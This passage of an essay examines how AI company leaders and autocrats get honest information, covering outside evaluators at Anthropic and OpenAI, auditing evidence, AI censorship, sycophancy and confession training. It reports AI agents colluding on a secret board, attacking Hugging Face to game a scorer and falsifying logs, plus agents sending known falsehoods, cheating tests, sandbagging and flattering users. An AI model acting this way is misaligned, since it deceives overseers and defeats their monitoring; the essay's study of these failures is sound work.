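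No reply from OpenAI seems to have become public by early December. The Democrats who wrote to the company had little power to demand answers because Republicans then controlled the House. A public promise from Altman would still have had some value, because breaking it would have embarrassed him in front of people who may later write the laws that govern his company.

*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, late November 2026) reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had reportedly found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping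 a model inside the company does not make it safe.

Weeks after the dismissals, worries about unreleased models were still reaching journalists. This could mean that many employees were not frightened into silence, or that some had stopped trusting internal channels and thought it safer to talk to a reporter. It does not show that staff were hiding anything from their leaders, who may have had the same worries.

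### Concerns that leave no public trace

Safety concerns usually become public only when they aren't resolved internally, because otherwise nobody involved has a reason to contact a journalist. The number of public disputes is therefore a poor measure of how well a company handles concerns. Suppose employees at one company raise 200 concerns in a year and the company quietly resolves 195 of them, while employees at a second company raise ten and it resolves five. Each company would have five public disputes, although the first resolved 97.5% of its concerns and the second only half. A third company, whose employees were too frightened to raise any concerns, would have no disputes and would appear to have the best record.

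The same problem affects comparisons between real companies. Most known disputes come from OpenAI. It may treat its critics worse than its rivals do, but journalists also watch it closely, and many of its former employees now work at organisations where they can speak freely. Few comparable cases are known from Meta, xAI or the Chinese companies, but this is not reassuring because those companies had disclosed no protection for employees who speak up.

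Nearly all the people in these cases were researchers with good prospects elsewhere, and several had savings or a public reputation. The record includes almost nothing about contractors, junior staff or people whose visas depend on their jobs, who have more to lose and are less likely to attract attention if punished.

OpenAI's exit agreements show that a lack of public complaints can be misleading. Hundreds of former employees may have signed a contract that forbade them to mention the contract itself. An outsider who looked for complaints about the agreements in 2023 would have found none and might have concluded that former employees were free to speak.

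AI companies could have an outside auditor publish how many safety concerns employees raised each year, how many led to a change, and how many of the people who raised them still worked there a year later. Those figures would leave out concerns that employees never raised. To estimate those, a company could survey employees on whether they have kept quiet about a danger. The survey could be anonymous, or it could randomly change some answers to protect respondents, but someone other than the company's leaders would have to run it.

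## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

A leader whose employees are afraid to speak honestly can ask outsiders whose careers depend on someone else. But outsiders usually want to be invited back, which can make them as cautious as employees. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat requires many polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor, who measured its emissions and reported them to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test different rules over two years. They applied these rules to about half of 473 plants, chosen at random:

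- A lottery decided which auditor went to which plant.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a common pool, so they no longer depended on the plant for payment.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), when 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that had broken a limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly on the plants that had not hired them, so the rules seem to have mattered more than the auditors' character.

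The plants with the new audits also cut their actual pollution, by a modest average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. The trial tested all the changes together, so it can't show which had the largest effect.

A chief executive who wants to know what the company's own teams are hiding is in the regulator's position, and can choose the evaluators without much harm. But if the public wants to know what the chief executive is hiding, an evaluator the company selects may be no more useful than the old auditors were, because the chief executive is now in the plant owner's position.

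### What METR found in the Hugging Face records

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, which tests advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research to study what its agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at OpenAI's offices. They analysed more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' secret message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning.

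The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and roughly 700 had joined the attack. People had previously believed only one or two were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The researchers also corrected the usual account of the motive. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their test. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that it would accept answers they had not earned. Some had also learned to falsify records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained small falsified passages.

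OpenAI had disclosed the message board three weeks earlier. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's own report, published on the same day as METR's, did not include the agents' actual messages or the prompt that started their work. But OpenAI did admit in the report that it had been unaware of the breach for a week and that its monitoring had been inadequate, so the bad news did not come only from outsiders.

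OpenAI also decided what the outsiders could investigate. Their questions covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded the company's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that an internal team had seen an agent using a message board in late May. METR's remit did not include why nobody acted on that sign, or the two employees' earlier e-mails to executives about poor monitoring.

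Within those limits, OpenAI was fairly open. It had planned a two-day visit, but it invited the researchers back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. However, it limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report had used more than a hundred.

Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that METR needs good relations with AI companies, and that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They stand by their conclusions but say these concerns affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR took no payment apart from about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for the research. Paying METR from a common pool would therefore not have removed the pressure, because AI companies could still deny it access, whereas plants in the Gujarat trial could not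 refuse the next auditor.

METR has since argued that independent researchers should lead or review investigations of the worst incidents (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). The researchers would need to be able to run the models involved and examine the training data.

### Terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, concluded that outsiders need the same access as employees. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that access to a team of embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI.

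Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six METR staff had begun work on these terms. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced more limited pilots with four organisations. Apollo and METR are looking for signs that models work against their developers, and METR will also test OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire is studying what happens inside models during training. The table compares the two companies' terms with the reformed audits in Gujarat.

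| | Gujarat | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator? | A lottery | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff |
| Who pays? | A common pool | METR took no payment for its first report, but used free computing | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing |
| What may they see? | The plant's emissions | About what Anthropic's risk staff see | Selected models, tests and records |
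| Who may redact or delay? | The plant had no say | Anthropic may redact certain categories but cannot veto a report | OpenAI may redact confidential information and request delays |
| Who can end it? | Not the plant | Anthropic, which offered access voluntarily | Transluce's pilot ends after six weeks, Apollo's after four months |
| May staff speak freely? | Auditors relied on measurements | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI restricts what Apollo may publish from conversations |

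Neither company has copied the most important feature of the Gujarat trial, which took the choice of auditor away from the audited plant. Anthropic does say that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could probably survive without any one company's money. But it can't study a company's unreleased models without that company's permission.

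OpenAI's pilots also fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman promised. A pilot can reasonably start small, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a deeper assessment in early 2027.

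Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish the results, which is the most important of its restrictions. The public will therefore learn nothing from the report about unreleased models, which may be the most dangerous. But the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, so it can hear bad news about those models without relying on the chief executive to pass it on.

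Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks more like contract work than outside scrutiny, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. But a leader who wants to find faults may not need a public report. In another exercise, one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, so nobody inside the company had to risk a career to point them out.

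### What employees may tell the evaluators

Evaluators can read records by themselves, but they need employees to tell them which records matter. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to evaluators, which should help if employees believe the encouragement is sincere. One of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October says the company's stated reason was how he had communicated with METR.

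Apollo's agreement with OpenAI restricts how it can use such conversations. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo says it cannot publish information based on employees' statements unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The rule has a sensible purpose, because an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. But Apollo presumably has to tell OpenAI what it heard to ask for confirmation. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, and only three people knew, the request could expose the engineer even if Apollo never names them. Apollo could avoid this by first searching the logs for independent proof, if it has access to them.

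### Redacted evidence

In Anthropic's first test of deeper access, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them.

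Readers could see that conclusion but little of the evidence behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to publish a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

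For this report, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. The terms it announced in October are narrower and cover set categories such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR had started work in August, so the broader right to redact may have been left over from older terms. An even earlier arrangement let Anthropic veto publication, though Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. The next high-access report should show whether the narrower categories make a difference.

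When a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, declined in a letter of 4 December to give it the full report. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check that work the way independent engineers in Gujarat could check an auditor's reading, by repeating it at the same plant.

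Access was still useful. In August, Anthropic had said in its public risk report that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version, which METR could read, added that exceeding this factor seemed plausible. METR calculated a value of 1.97 for one leading indicator from the private figures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's leaders already knew about the uncertainty, but METR let outsiders compare the company's public and private accounts.

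In May, METR (2026) also found that an earlier Anthropic risk report had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, and judged the report's evidence inadequate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Both times, METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low.

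### Friendships and capture

That agreement reassures readers only if they think METR would have spoken up had it disagreed. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks many of these ties would disqualify an accountant. METR's published criticisms are evidence against the charge, but they aren't conclusive, because an evaluator could be candid about a survey error and still be lenient about a more serious problem.

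Anthropic compares its arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) offers some support for that model. The largest banks in each American supervisory district get more of the examiners' time than similar banks that rank lower in other districts. The banks that got more attention held safer loans and had steadier results, and they didn't grow more slowly or earn less.

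But examiners differ greatly in how strict they are. Some American banks alternate between federal and state examiners on a fixed schedule, and *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this to compare the two at the same bank. Federal examiners lowered a bank's safety rating almost twice as often. Banks failed more often in states where the state examiners were more lenient. The study linked this leniency partly to concern for the local economy and found no sign that it came from hopes of a job in banking, so evaluators can be too lenient even when they have nothing personal to gain.

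Proximity to the banks they oversaw seems to have caused trouble for supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report, based on interviews, described supervisors who deferred to the banks and staff who were afraid to contradict their own bosses. It is weaker evidence than the two statistical studies, but it suggests that an evaluator's staff can also be afraid to speak up, like the staff of the company it examines.

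None of these studies isolates the effect of stationing examiners inside a bank. Bank examiners also have powers that METR lacks. A bank cannot send them away and their agencies can order it to change, while METR can only persuade the company or publish its findings.

### Adapting the Gujarat rules

AI companies could move closer to the Gujarat design without waiting for a regulator. They could pay into a fund run by an independent body, which would choose among qualified evaluators by lottery and guarantee them access for several years. A company that rejected an evaluator would have to give the body a reason, such as a conflict of interest. Evaluators would then not have to worry about whether the company would invite them back.

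The obvious objection is that a lottery would spread secrets among more organisations, and evaluators are attractive targets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to publicly available models, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Few organisations have the necessary skills, so a lottery might also have only four or five entrants, some of whose staff would know people at the company.

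Repeat checks would be easier to introduce. Suppose an evaluator gains 1 by softening a finding, because the company becomes more likely to invite it back, and would lose 20 in reputation if somebody exposed this. If a second team with the same access repeats one assessment in ten and always exposes the softening, the expected loss is 2. That is more than the gain, so the evaluator does better by reporting honestly. The second team could see everything the company redacts from the public version, so secrecy would not prevent the check. However, the company must not be free to choose both teams.

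A legal requirement would also make evaluations harder to cancel. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. If developers can choose and pay their own auditors, the audits will have the same weakness as those in Gujarat before the trial.

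## Whether AI systems can supply the honesty that frightened people withhold

Outside evaluators need a company's permission to enter and its employees' help to know where to look. An AI system that already works for the leader needs neither. It has no salary, shares or visa to lose, and it can read every test log and complaint and report directly to the leader. It can also read the engineers' own notes, bypassing the five managers who, in an earlier illustration, lost two-thirds of all warnings.

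In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Molly Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, told Truex that AI might make governments less dependent on human informants, whose incentives can differ from the government's. The historian Yuval Harari had gone further in 2018, arguing that autocracies' desire to concentrate all information in one place, a handicap in the twentieth century, might become their "decisive advantage". Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, calls this a misperception. The hope is justified only if the system's data contain the truth and the system reports it.

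### What frightened people leave out of the data

People who fear a ruler hide their views from machines as well as from officials. The more a state represses its citizens, the less useful information their words contain, and the worse an AI system trained on those words performs. The political scientist Eddie Yang called this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023).

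Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 citizens are angry with their government but only 30 of them dare to say so online. The other 270 post nothing, while the 700 contented citizens all post. A system that reads every post finds that about 4% of the writers are angry (30 of 730). It would find the same 4% if it read the posts of a million citizens. A ruler can't subtract this distortion the way the people running a garbled survey can, because nobody knows how many citizens are keeping quiet, and the number may change after every arrest.

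Yang tested the idea on censorship by scoring 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo with a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive content. AI was less accurate at censoring when there had been more censorship and repression beforehand. Its accuracy fell further in a crisis, when people began to say what they had been hiding. More data from the same censored network barely helped, according to Farrell, but Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved accuracy significantly, which means censors benefit from free speech in other countries.

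In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the Hong Kong democracy activist Law (2026) is more doubtful about foreign data. He notes that people on Weibo use puns and coded phrases that rarely appear on Western networks, and cites research in which extra data did not offset the political bias. Both accounts can be right if foreign posts repair only part of the damage.

Self-censorship seems common enough to cause such damage. *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022) reports a survey in which 90.4% of 523 Chinese social media users admitted to at least some self-censorship. Their reasons included avoiding deleted posts, suspended accounts and police summonses.

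A ruler can't fully escape the problem by using a foreign model. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, trained language software on Baidu Baike, a Chinese encyclopedia subject to censorship, and separately on the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. The two versions learned very different associations with words about democracy, freedom and protest. Yang (2024) points out in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that Baidu Baike had over 27 million entries and the Chinese Wikipedia about 1.3 million. A developer who wants a lot of Chinese text will therefore mostly collect censored text. Fortune (2026) describes an audit that tested older American models with 6,051 prompts about 37 countries. The models tended to describe countries with less press freedom more favourably when asked in the country's main language than when asked in English. A ruler who questions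 such a model in that language may get answers shaped by the state's own propaganda.

Yang's experiment measured how well AI can recognise forbidden opinions for a censor, not how well it can tell a ruler how many people hold them. Both tasks depend on opinions that people hide, so the result probably applies to the ruler too. It matters much less for facts that don't depend on anyone's candour, such as electricity use or the results of a software test. An AI system can even run the test itself. The head of an AI company may therefore learn more from AI about how a model behaves than about what the engineers think of it.

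### False alarms and reluctant enforcers

Before Yang's evidence appeared, *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) had argued more broadly that AI can weaken autocracies by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost). Officials falsify figures that affect their careers, and a system trained on those figures repeats the falsehoods. If it predicts that a district will be calm, officials there have even more reason to report calm, and the next version learns from their reports. Journalists and researchers expose biased algorithms in democracies, but few people in autocracies can safely do so. Farrell later described the article's arguments as "plausibility claims" and credited Yang with the harder work of testing a similar one.

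Even with honest data, someone has to decide how suspicious a message or person must look before the system raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more real threats but also many innocent people, who then have a grievance, while raising it misses more threats. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) calls this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. In one of the paper's examples, a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. It will catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one alarm in a thousand is genuine.

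Anastasopoulos and Lian's claim that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic is true only if accuracy stays the same. A system that was 99.99% accurate would flag about 100 innocent people, and one alarm in 11 would be genuine. The other two problems they raise are harder to fix with better engineering. People change their behaviour once they learn what the system looks for, and local officials distort the information it receives. Officials may suppress alerts when leaders demand stability and inflate them when leaders demand vigilance.

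Officials can also tamper with an automated system directly. During the pandemic, China gave residents a coloured health code that determined whether they could travel. In 2022, when depositors in Henan province wanted to protest over a banking scandal, local officials reportedly turned their codes red to keep them at home. Anyone in Beijing who relied on the codes would have mistaken the angry depositors for a health risk.

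The calibration dilemma is milder for a leader who is looking for safety warnings, because a false alarm about a product wastes an engineer's time, whereas one about a citizen may put an innocent person in detention. Suppose a company's staff write 100,000 messages a month, of which ten describe a real danger. A system that is 99% accurate would flag about 1,010 messages. Checking them at ten minutes each would take about 170 hours, or roughly a month's work for one full-time employee, and a company that cared about the ten dangers would pay for that.

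Rulers also need people to act on what AI finds. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that "seeing is not enforcing", because the people who carry out a regime's orders can shirk, disobey or defect. This brings back the original dilemma, since a ruler has to know whether the police will obey, and the police have strong reasons to hide their doubts. With AI workforces loyal to one leader, that leader would no longer depend on the police and would lose one of the last reasons to care what they think.

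### Training on approval

The way developers train an AI model can lead it to flatter people, even without the fear or ambition that might motivate a ruler's adviser. In a common method, the model writes two answers to the same question, a person picks the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like it. When the person is mistaken and can't check, they will often pick the answer that agrees with them over the truthful one. Over many thousands of choices, the model learns to agree, much as Prendergast's workers learn to say what the boss expects.

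The result is sycophancy. *Pander Score* (2026) defines one form of it, called pandering, in which a model's support for a factual claim follows the opinion the user seems to hold, beyond any new evidence the user has supplied. OpenAI has found that models can become too agreeable when training gives too much weight to people's preferences. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) cites a Nature paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which reports that training models to be warm can also make them more sycophantic, as well as less accurate.

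*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) gave models questions together with a user's wrong answer. On average, the models agreed with the wrong answer 63.7% of the time, with rates ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Suppose a leader is wrong about one project in five and tells a model her view. If it agrees with her 95% of the time when she is right and 63.7% when she is wrong, its agreement lowers the chance that she is wrong only from 20% to about 14%. She would learn about as much from the silence of the five managers. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

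It is less clear whether models flatter important people more. In the same experiments, the rate changed by at most 4.4% for any model when users presented themselves as advanced rather than as beginners. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) objects that these labels described skill, not institutional authority, and argues that models do give way when the opinion comes from someone with a recognised title, such as a board-certified physician. But that physician was a third party mentioned in the prompt, not the user. Neither set of experiments shows how a model responds when its user runs the company that owns it.

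If models flatter everyone equally, a leader can protect herself simply by asking before she gives her opinion, though this works poorly on human subordinates. She could also have two colleagues ask the same question while claiming opposite views, then compare the answers. But access to all her e-mail, which makes a system promising as an informant, may also let it infer her opinion and flatter her more effectively.

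Asking a model whether it flatters people is not very useful. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of their own behaviour with what they did. When the question was direct, the correlation was only 0.04, and the models almost always denied being sycophantic. They understated their bad behaviour less when asked about AI assistants in general, but those answers seemed to reflect what AI assistants usually do and revealed little about the particular model.

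The published figures are also hard to compare. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five main ways of measuring sycophancy, none of which checks whether people perceive the answers as flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a comparison with human advisers. When people asked for advice about their relationships with others, AI systems approved of the user's actions more often than human advisers did, even when those actions were unsafe or unethical.

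### Agents with a goal and something to hide

AI agents can also mislead people to complete a task. *Trilemma* (2026) studied agents acting for employees who wanted something for a confidential reason. To pursue the request, an agent had to mislead others, reveal the reason or refuse to explain. Twenty agents identified a claim as false in their private reasoning and sent it anyway. Eighteen of them first gave reasons to dismiss the doubt, and 12 of those ended up treating the claim as true.

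Like NASA's safety posters, an added instruction to be honest made little difference. The agents made 30 false claims without it and 28 with it. They had recognised 21 of the 30 as false before sending them, but only 12 of the 28 with the instruction, so it also made false claims harder to detect for anyone reading the agents' reasoning. If each department has an AI agent that works towards the department's goals, the leader may get the same softened reports as before, but sooner.

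Newer models are more forthcoming about flaws in the tasks they are given. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested 44 model versions on tasks in which the tests conflicted with the instructions, so an agent could cheat by satisfying a faulty test. About 83% of the agents that did not cheat mentioned the conflict in their final report, compared with about 51% of those that did. Among agents that did not cheat, an automatic check found this disclosure in 55% of reports from versions released before July 2026 and in 87% of reports from later versions. Claude Opus 5 disclosed the conflict in all 60 of its reports. Leaders can expect better information from recent models, but the reports are still least complete when the agent has done something wrong.

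### Rewarding a model for admitting misconduct

OpenAI has tried to fix that weakness with a method that resembles immunity for pilots. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgements. A separate scoring model rewards the confession only for honesty. Nothing in the confession affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats and admits it keeps the reward for cheating and gets another for the admission.

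OpenAI then ran tests designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, including those in which it behaved well. The share of its misconduct that went unreported would therefore be about 9% if it misbehaved in half the cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth. OpenAI says that nearly all the failures came from genuine confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake the model had not noticed.

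One experiment trained a model to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, using a scorer that was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the scorer by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. The same scorer judged the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain that a model that cheats on a task may still confess because lying takes more effort than telling the truth. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the scorer, so it does better by cheating. A lie in the confession might also succeed half the time. But the model can easily show how it cheated, and the scorer can easily check that admission. If the scorer accepts honest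 confessions more than half the time, the model does better by confessing honestly.

The argument is weakest when the misconduct is subtle. Suppose a model has distorted a measurement in a way that the scorer would notice only 1% of the time, while an honest explanation is so technical that the scorer would reject it 5% of the time. The model would score better by confessing to a trivial fault and leaving out the serious one. Leaders most need to hear about serious faults that are hard to detect, and more capable models will probably be better at predicting what a scorer will miss.

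A later round of training made the model much more likely to say plainly that its bad behaviour had broken an instruction. But its confessions seemed to get worse in a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. The model had learned that OpenAI would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the failed confessions, it admitted giving wrong answers but not that it gave them to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline. They also warn that a model may answer questions honestly without volunteering information that nobody thought to ask for.

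Models can also confess to things they have not done. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about traits that nobody had trained into them. An older model, Llama 3.3, falsely admitted to four of these traits, including inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. *Split Personality Training* (2026) takes another approach. It trains an honest persona in a small add-on that is switched off while the main model answers, so this training cannot change how the model normally behaves.

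### How far the likeness to immunity holds

Barak and colleagues compare confessions to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in. The FAA waives penalties for pilots who report violations only if the violations were unintended, while confession training lets the model keep its reward even for deliberate cheating. Pilots also have to believe the FAA's promise before they file a report, but confession training doesn't depend on the model believing a promise, because the training itself makes honest confessions more likely.

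The protection is also narrower in another way. It covers only the reward for one answer, but OpenAI wants confessions so that it can find bad behaviour and improve its training. A model that admits to sandbagging therefore gives OpenAI a reason to change it. This makes no difference to a model with no aims beyond the task, but a model trying to preserve its own goals would have a reason to lie, and OpenAI's separate rewards would not remove that reason.

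Confessions also cover only part of what a leader needs to know. They concern the model's own conduct and are given on request, so they are closest to a pilot's report of flying at the wrong altitude. Rocha, by contrast, had done nothing wrong and had to tell his managers, unasked, that their shuttle might be damaged. OpenAI's tests do not show that a model trained to confess would tell a chief executive that a favourite project was failing. Developers could apply the same idea to such warnings by rewarding a model's assessment of a project separately from how useful the model is to the person in charge. But the scorer would need to know whether the project was failing, which is much harder to check than the number of words in a sentence.

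### An adviser the leader can retrain

A leader who dislikes an AI system's warnings can have it retrained, replaced or told to stop. The company loses no scarce employee and faces no claim for wrongful dismissal, and other copies of the model will not resign in protest. Whistleblower laws such as California's SB 53 protect employees but not AI systems. In Myerson's terms, an AI adviser has no court to defend it. The engineers told to retrain it might object, but they would then need protection from retaliation, which the AI system was supposed to make unnecessary.

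The leader may punish honesty without meaning to. Suppose a system raises 20 warnings a year and five turn out to be right. The leader reasonably asks engineers to reduce the false alarms. But if they use the leader's own ratings to decide which warnings were useful, the next version will drop the kinds of warnings that annoyed the leader, including some that were right.

China shows how a government can reshape the AI systems that people consult. The political scientist Jennifer Pan told Truex that regulations require models on the Chinese market to censor their answers, and that companies have complied. After the rules came out, the models stopped answering questions about forbidden topics, people and events. When Pan used the Chinese model DeepSeek to plan a relative's visit to the Great Wall, Mao Zedong came up in the conversation and the whole chat disappeared, including the ticket information.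 Roberts said that DeepSeek refused to answer some questions about Chinese legal documents and got others wrong.

These rules are for the public, and China's leaders could keep uncensored models for themselves. But local officials who use the censored ones may pass the omissions on to their superiors without noticing. Roberts similarly said that a government whose AI handles politics badly could undermine its own surveillance.

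Outsiders can test an AI system's candour repeatedly, which is an advantage over human advisers. An independent body could keep a copy of the system from before each retraining, ask both versions the same questions about the leader's projects, and tell the board if the retrained version gives fewer warnings. It could also plant known faults in test projects and count how many the system reports. No company has shown that such checks work, and a capable model might recognise the planted faults as a test. The checks would also fail if the leader could choose or dismiss whoever ran them.

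### Staff who write less down

An AI system that reads employees' messages can create a small version of Yang's dilemma inside a company. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how people under surveillance switch from public posts to private chats, invent coded language or leave their phones at home. Those people are citizens avoiding the police, so employees may react less strongly. But employees can easily talk in the corridor instead, and the system would then find nothing in their messages and report no problems.

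An AI system that monitors written records can be worth having even if it leads engineers to write down fewer doubts. Suppose engineers write down 40 serious doubts a year and 12 reach the leader through managers. If the system finds 90% of the written doubts, the leader hears more than before as long as engineers still write down at least 14. If they write down fewer, the leader hears less than before. Colleagues also lose the chance to read those doubts and build on them, and investigators can't find them after an accident.

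Engineers would have less reason to stop putting their doubts in writing if the leader could not use the system to identify who had them. An outside body could run the system and remove identifying details from what it passes on, as NASA does with pilots' reports, but this offers little protection in a small team. The staff would also have to believe that the leader could not search the same messages another way, even though most leaders own the servers.
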